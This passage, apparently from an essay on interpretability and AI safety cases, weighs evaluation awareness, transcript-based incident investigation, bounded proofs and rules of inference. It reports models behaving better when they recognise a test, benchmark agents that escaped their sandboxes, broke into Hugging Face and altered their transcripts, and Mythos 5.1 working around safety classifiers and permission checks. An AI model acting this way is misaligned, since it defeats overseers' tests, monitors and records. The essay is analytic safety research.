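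That essay's criticism is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction. The estimate matters because the audit could understate how often the model misbehaves in real use. As a rough example, suppose the audit finds misbehaviour in 1 percent of transcripts, all of it among the 57 percent where awareness of the test didn't shape a choice. The rate within that group is 1/0.57, or about 1.75 percent. If real use resembles that group, the audit's 1 percent is only a little over half the true rate.

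The effect might also be larger. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment was quick and covered a single, rather artificial environment. White-box methods could help measure the effect more widely. Anthropic had already tried inhibiting the internal representations of evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview.

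*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the new card, tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment remains low. It also calls small changes in such risk assessments ultimately "a function of vibes", because evaluators gather a lot of data and then make a judgement.

### When investigators have only the transcripts

The investigators of one of the year's most serious incidents did not report using evidence from inside the models. In July 2026, agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, found that neither METR's 91-page report nor OpenAI's own 51-page report contains the words "activation",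 "interpretability" or "mechanistic".

The transcripts were imperfect evidence because the agents had looked for ways to alter them. METR found successful small alterations in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, and said it might have missed better ones. METR also couldn't question the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable even to its own researchers.

Developers now want internal evidence for cases like this. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to build a full account of a network from its components. Over the past year, it has turned to work that could help with safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*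 (2025) describes a similar move by Google DeepMind's team away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Neither team needs a composition rule for its new work, because an explanation of why a model did something is a mechanism claim.

### A published safety argument

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has this form. Its argument about misalignment in high-stakes settings consists of eight claims, none of which is about a layer, head, circuit or feature. They include the claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low.

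White-box evidence could enter through the third claim, that severe misalignment which nobody has noticed, and which affects the model's behaviour everywhere, is "very unlikely". Anthropic gives four reasons for it:

1. Experience with earlier models makes such misalignment unlikely.
2. Experiments with deliberately harmful training make it somewhat unlikely.
3. The training processes actually used make it somewhat unlikely.
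4. The alignment assessment makes it unlikely.

Alignment assessments include analyses like the one for Mythos 5.1, so evidence from inside the network is at most one part of the fourth reason.

The conclusion is stronger than any one of the four reasons supports, which is justified only if the reasons are at least partly independent. If a model could behave well in an assessment because it recognised the test, earlier models may have done the same, which would undermine both the first and fourth reasons. Anthropic lists as a limitation of the argument that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. White-box evidence might be most useful here, because it could show whether the reasons share this weakness.

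Tests of parts outside the network can more directly support the fifth claim, that safeguards are likely to mitigate the harm if some misalignment exists. To support this claim, Anthropic describes monitoring, sandboxes and reviews of code changes, which testers can check in much the same way as other software.

### Proofs on bounded domains

Some supporters of formal methods accept that nobody will prove a language model safe in general. They propose proving limited facts about parts of the model, each over a stated domain. One such fact might be that a group of heads can't activate a forbidden feature on any input in the domain. They compare this to securing a web browser. No one can prove that a browser will never crash, but engineers can prove that certain routines never misuse memory, or that a repair removes a fault without causing new ones.

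Researchers would find the mechanism responsible for a failure, change it, and then prove that the failure is gone and that other behaviour in the domain hasn't changed. This procedure answers the objection that many different circuits can fit the same behaviour, because the explanation wouldn't have to be unique. If a different group of parts could also produce the failure, a formal search would find an input on which it did so.

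The weakest premise is that the inputs people worry about fall into definable domains. Memory safety has an exact definition, but "requests for help with a weapon" doesn't. There are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token GPT-2 prompts, and no formal rule separates the harmful ones from the rest.

Small domains may not require any analysis of parts. For example, 15 templates, 100 possible names, and fixed places and objects give 15 × 100 × 99 = 148,500 versions of the sentences about Mary and John. A researcher can run GPT-2 small on all of them and measure exactly how often the whole model is right.

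Proofs about parts are therefore most useful for domains that are too large to test exhaustively but simple enough to define. The refund form, for example, has eight-digit order numbers and a million possible amounts, so it allows 10¹⁴ inputs. Testing them all at a million a second would take more than three years. But for this claim, a line of ordinary code that compares the refund with the payment would take much less work than a proof about the weights.

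The browser comparison also makes proofs about a transformer's parts look easier than they are. An operating system can isolate a browser's processes from one another, but a transformer's parts share the residual stream, so a proof about one part must include proved limits on what the others write there.

The best reply is that the surrounding software can enforce the domain. If the agent accepts only completed forms, the proof covers everything it will receive, and the software can pass any other input to a person. Enforcing the domain answers the first objection for narrow products, but not for a general chatbot, whose users expect to type anything. Developers could also use limited proofs to check repairs, which they need to do whether or not the whole model is safe. Provable circuits have so far come only from small image networks, so even the narrow version is untried on a large language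 model.

### The cases that a summary leaves out

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that explaining a model through its parts will work. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can grasp may be a paragraph long. If such a short explanation were complete, they argue, it would suggest that the model could be far smaller. The explanation must therefore leave things out, probably the rare, awkward cases, where the risks often lie.

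An explanation that matches a model on 99 percent of inputs leaves 1 percent unexplained, and that 1 percent could include every case of a rare behavior. For example, when Anthropic monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or starting other agents with permission checks off, in fewer than 0.01 percent of completions, which is less than a hundredth of the unexplained share.

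Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's past results. In a 2021 study, a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when researchers used a different set of sentences. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of components involved in one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. These components did less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

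The argument about lost cases assumes that every simplification leaves some inputs out. The intervals that verifiers use leave none out, so a claim proved with them has no hidden exceptions, though the intervals may be too loose to prove anything. A computer can check the proof, so a person doesn't have to keep track of all of it at once.

That reply works only for networks on which verifiers succeed. The objection still applies to large language models, because nearly everything researchers know about their parts comes from sampled inputs. In their review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), who support the field, accept part of the objection. They say that networks don't divide naturally into neurons, heads or layers. They also define understanding a network partly as being able to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, and an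 explanation that misses rare cases doesn't meet that definition.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to work from the top down, reading and adjusting patterns of activity across many neurons. The descriptions in Anthropic's recent cards are similar in that they summarise the activity at a token without dividing it into circuits. But working at a higher level doesn't solve the problem of rare cases either. A pattern labelled "dishonesty" can miss some dishonest answers, just as a sparse-autoencoder feature can miss some examples of its concept, so both would have to pass the same tests of sensitivity.

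### Rules for getting from evidence to a claim

Hu and colleagues locate the trouble elsewhere. Researchers have many ways of observing and changing a network, they argue, but no shared rules about what each result allows them to conclude. They propose a starting point and five principles. The starting point is that every result depends partly on how researchers measured it. The principles then ask them to

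1. treat the choice of part (neuron, head, circuit or something else) as a hypothesis
2. distinguish information that is present in the network from information that the network uses
3. distinguish showing that a part matters from showing what it does
4. work out how the parts' jobs depend on one another
5. check what stays the same across conditions and training runs, and reconsider the choice of part if necessary.

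For the refund agent, the second principle would rule out concluding that the model uses the "needs approval" feature merely because it fires at the right time. The fourth would call for an experiment on several parts together. Hu and colleagues give an example from mice, where either half of a brain region can keep a planned movement in memory. If researchers briefly silence one half, its activity soon recovers, but if they silence both, the activity doesn't recover before the movement is due. Silencing only one half would not have shown how the two support each other, much as removing only the name-movers in GPT-2 doesn't show the role of their backups.

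The comparison with neuroscience may be limited, because researchers can copy a network, run it twice on the same input and set every unit to a chosen value, none of which they can do with a mouse's brain. For small networks, they can also prove things that no brain experiment could show. Perhaps the field needs stronger methods more than it needs rules of inference. Hu and colleagues also set no thresholds, so two researchers could follow every principle and still disagree about whether the evidence is enough.

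Even without thresholds, the rules can show that some conclusions don't follow. Statistics could supply the thresholds. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as an estimate, state its uncertainty, and test it against explicit alternatives.

The more serious limit for safety is that satisfying all five principles gives a researcher only a well-supported mechanism, the first of the four kinds of claim. To claim that a behavior holds across a bounded domain, occurs at a certain rate or never occurs, the researcher still needs a proof, a representative sample or an enforced limit.

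### Why a failed test can settle more than a passed one

A safety argument usually needs all its premises to be true. Suppose the developers of the refund agent rely on five, such as "the monitor fires on every attempt to bypass approval", and consider each 90 percent likely, independently of the others. The chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. Testing one premise raises that chance to 0.9⁴, or 66 percent, if the test confirms the premise completely, and lowers it to zero if the test refutes the premise.

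A failed test refutes the argument, but its conclusion may still be true. If the monitor is broken, the developers no longer have the reason they gave for believing the agent is safe, though the agent is still safe if it never tries to bypass approval.

Internal evidence has already been useful for contradicting a single premise of an argument about a model, which doesn't require explaining the whole model. The signs of awareness that Anthropic found in Mythos 5 count against the view that its reckless actions were honest mistakes that clearer rules would prevent. A model that recognises a rule while breaking it may need more than a clearer rule. Similarly, the references to grading during the emotional-support conversation undermine any argument that the model behaved well there without regarding the conversation as a test.

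The reverse inference is much weaker. If the descriptions had contained no reference to grading, the model might still have recognised the test in a way that the method missed. Similarly, an inactive feature is weak evidence that its concept is absent.

Removing an attention head may change nothing because other heads compensate, so finding no change refutes a premise only if the developers said beforehand what the removal should change.

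An argument can also still hold after a part fails its test if it includes a second, independent safeguard. Suppose a sealed network would stop attacks that a monitor missed. If the monitor fails, the developers are relying on the network alone, and they have to check whether the seal holds and whether one fault could defeat both safeguards. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, the network wasn't sealed, and the monitor would have missed nearly all of Mythos 5's actions.
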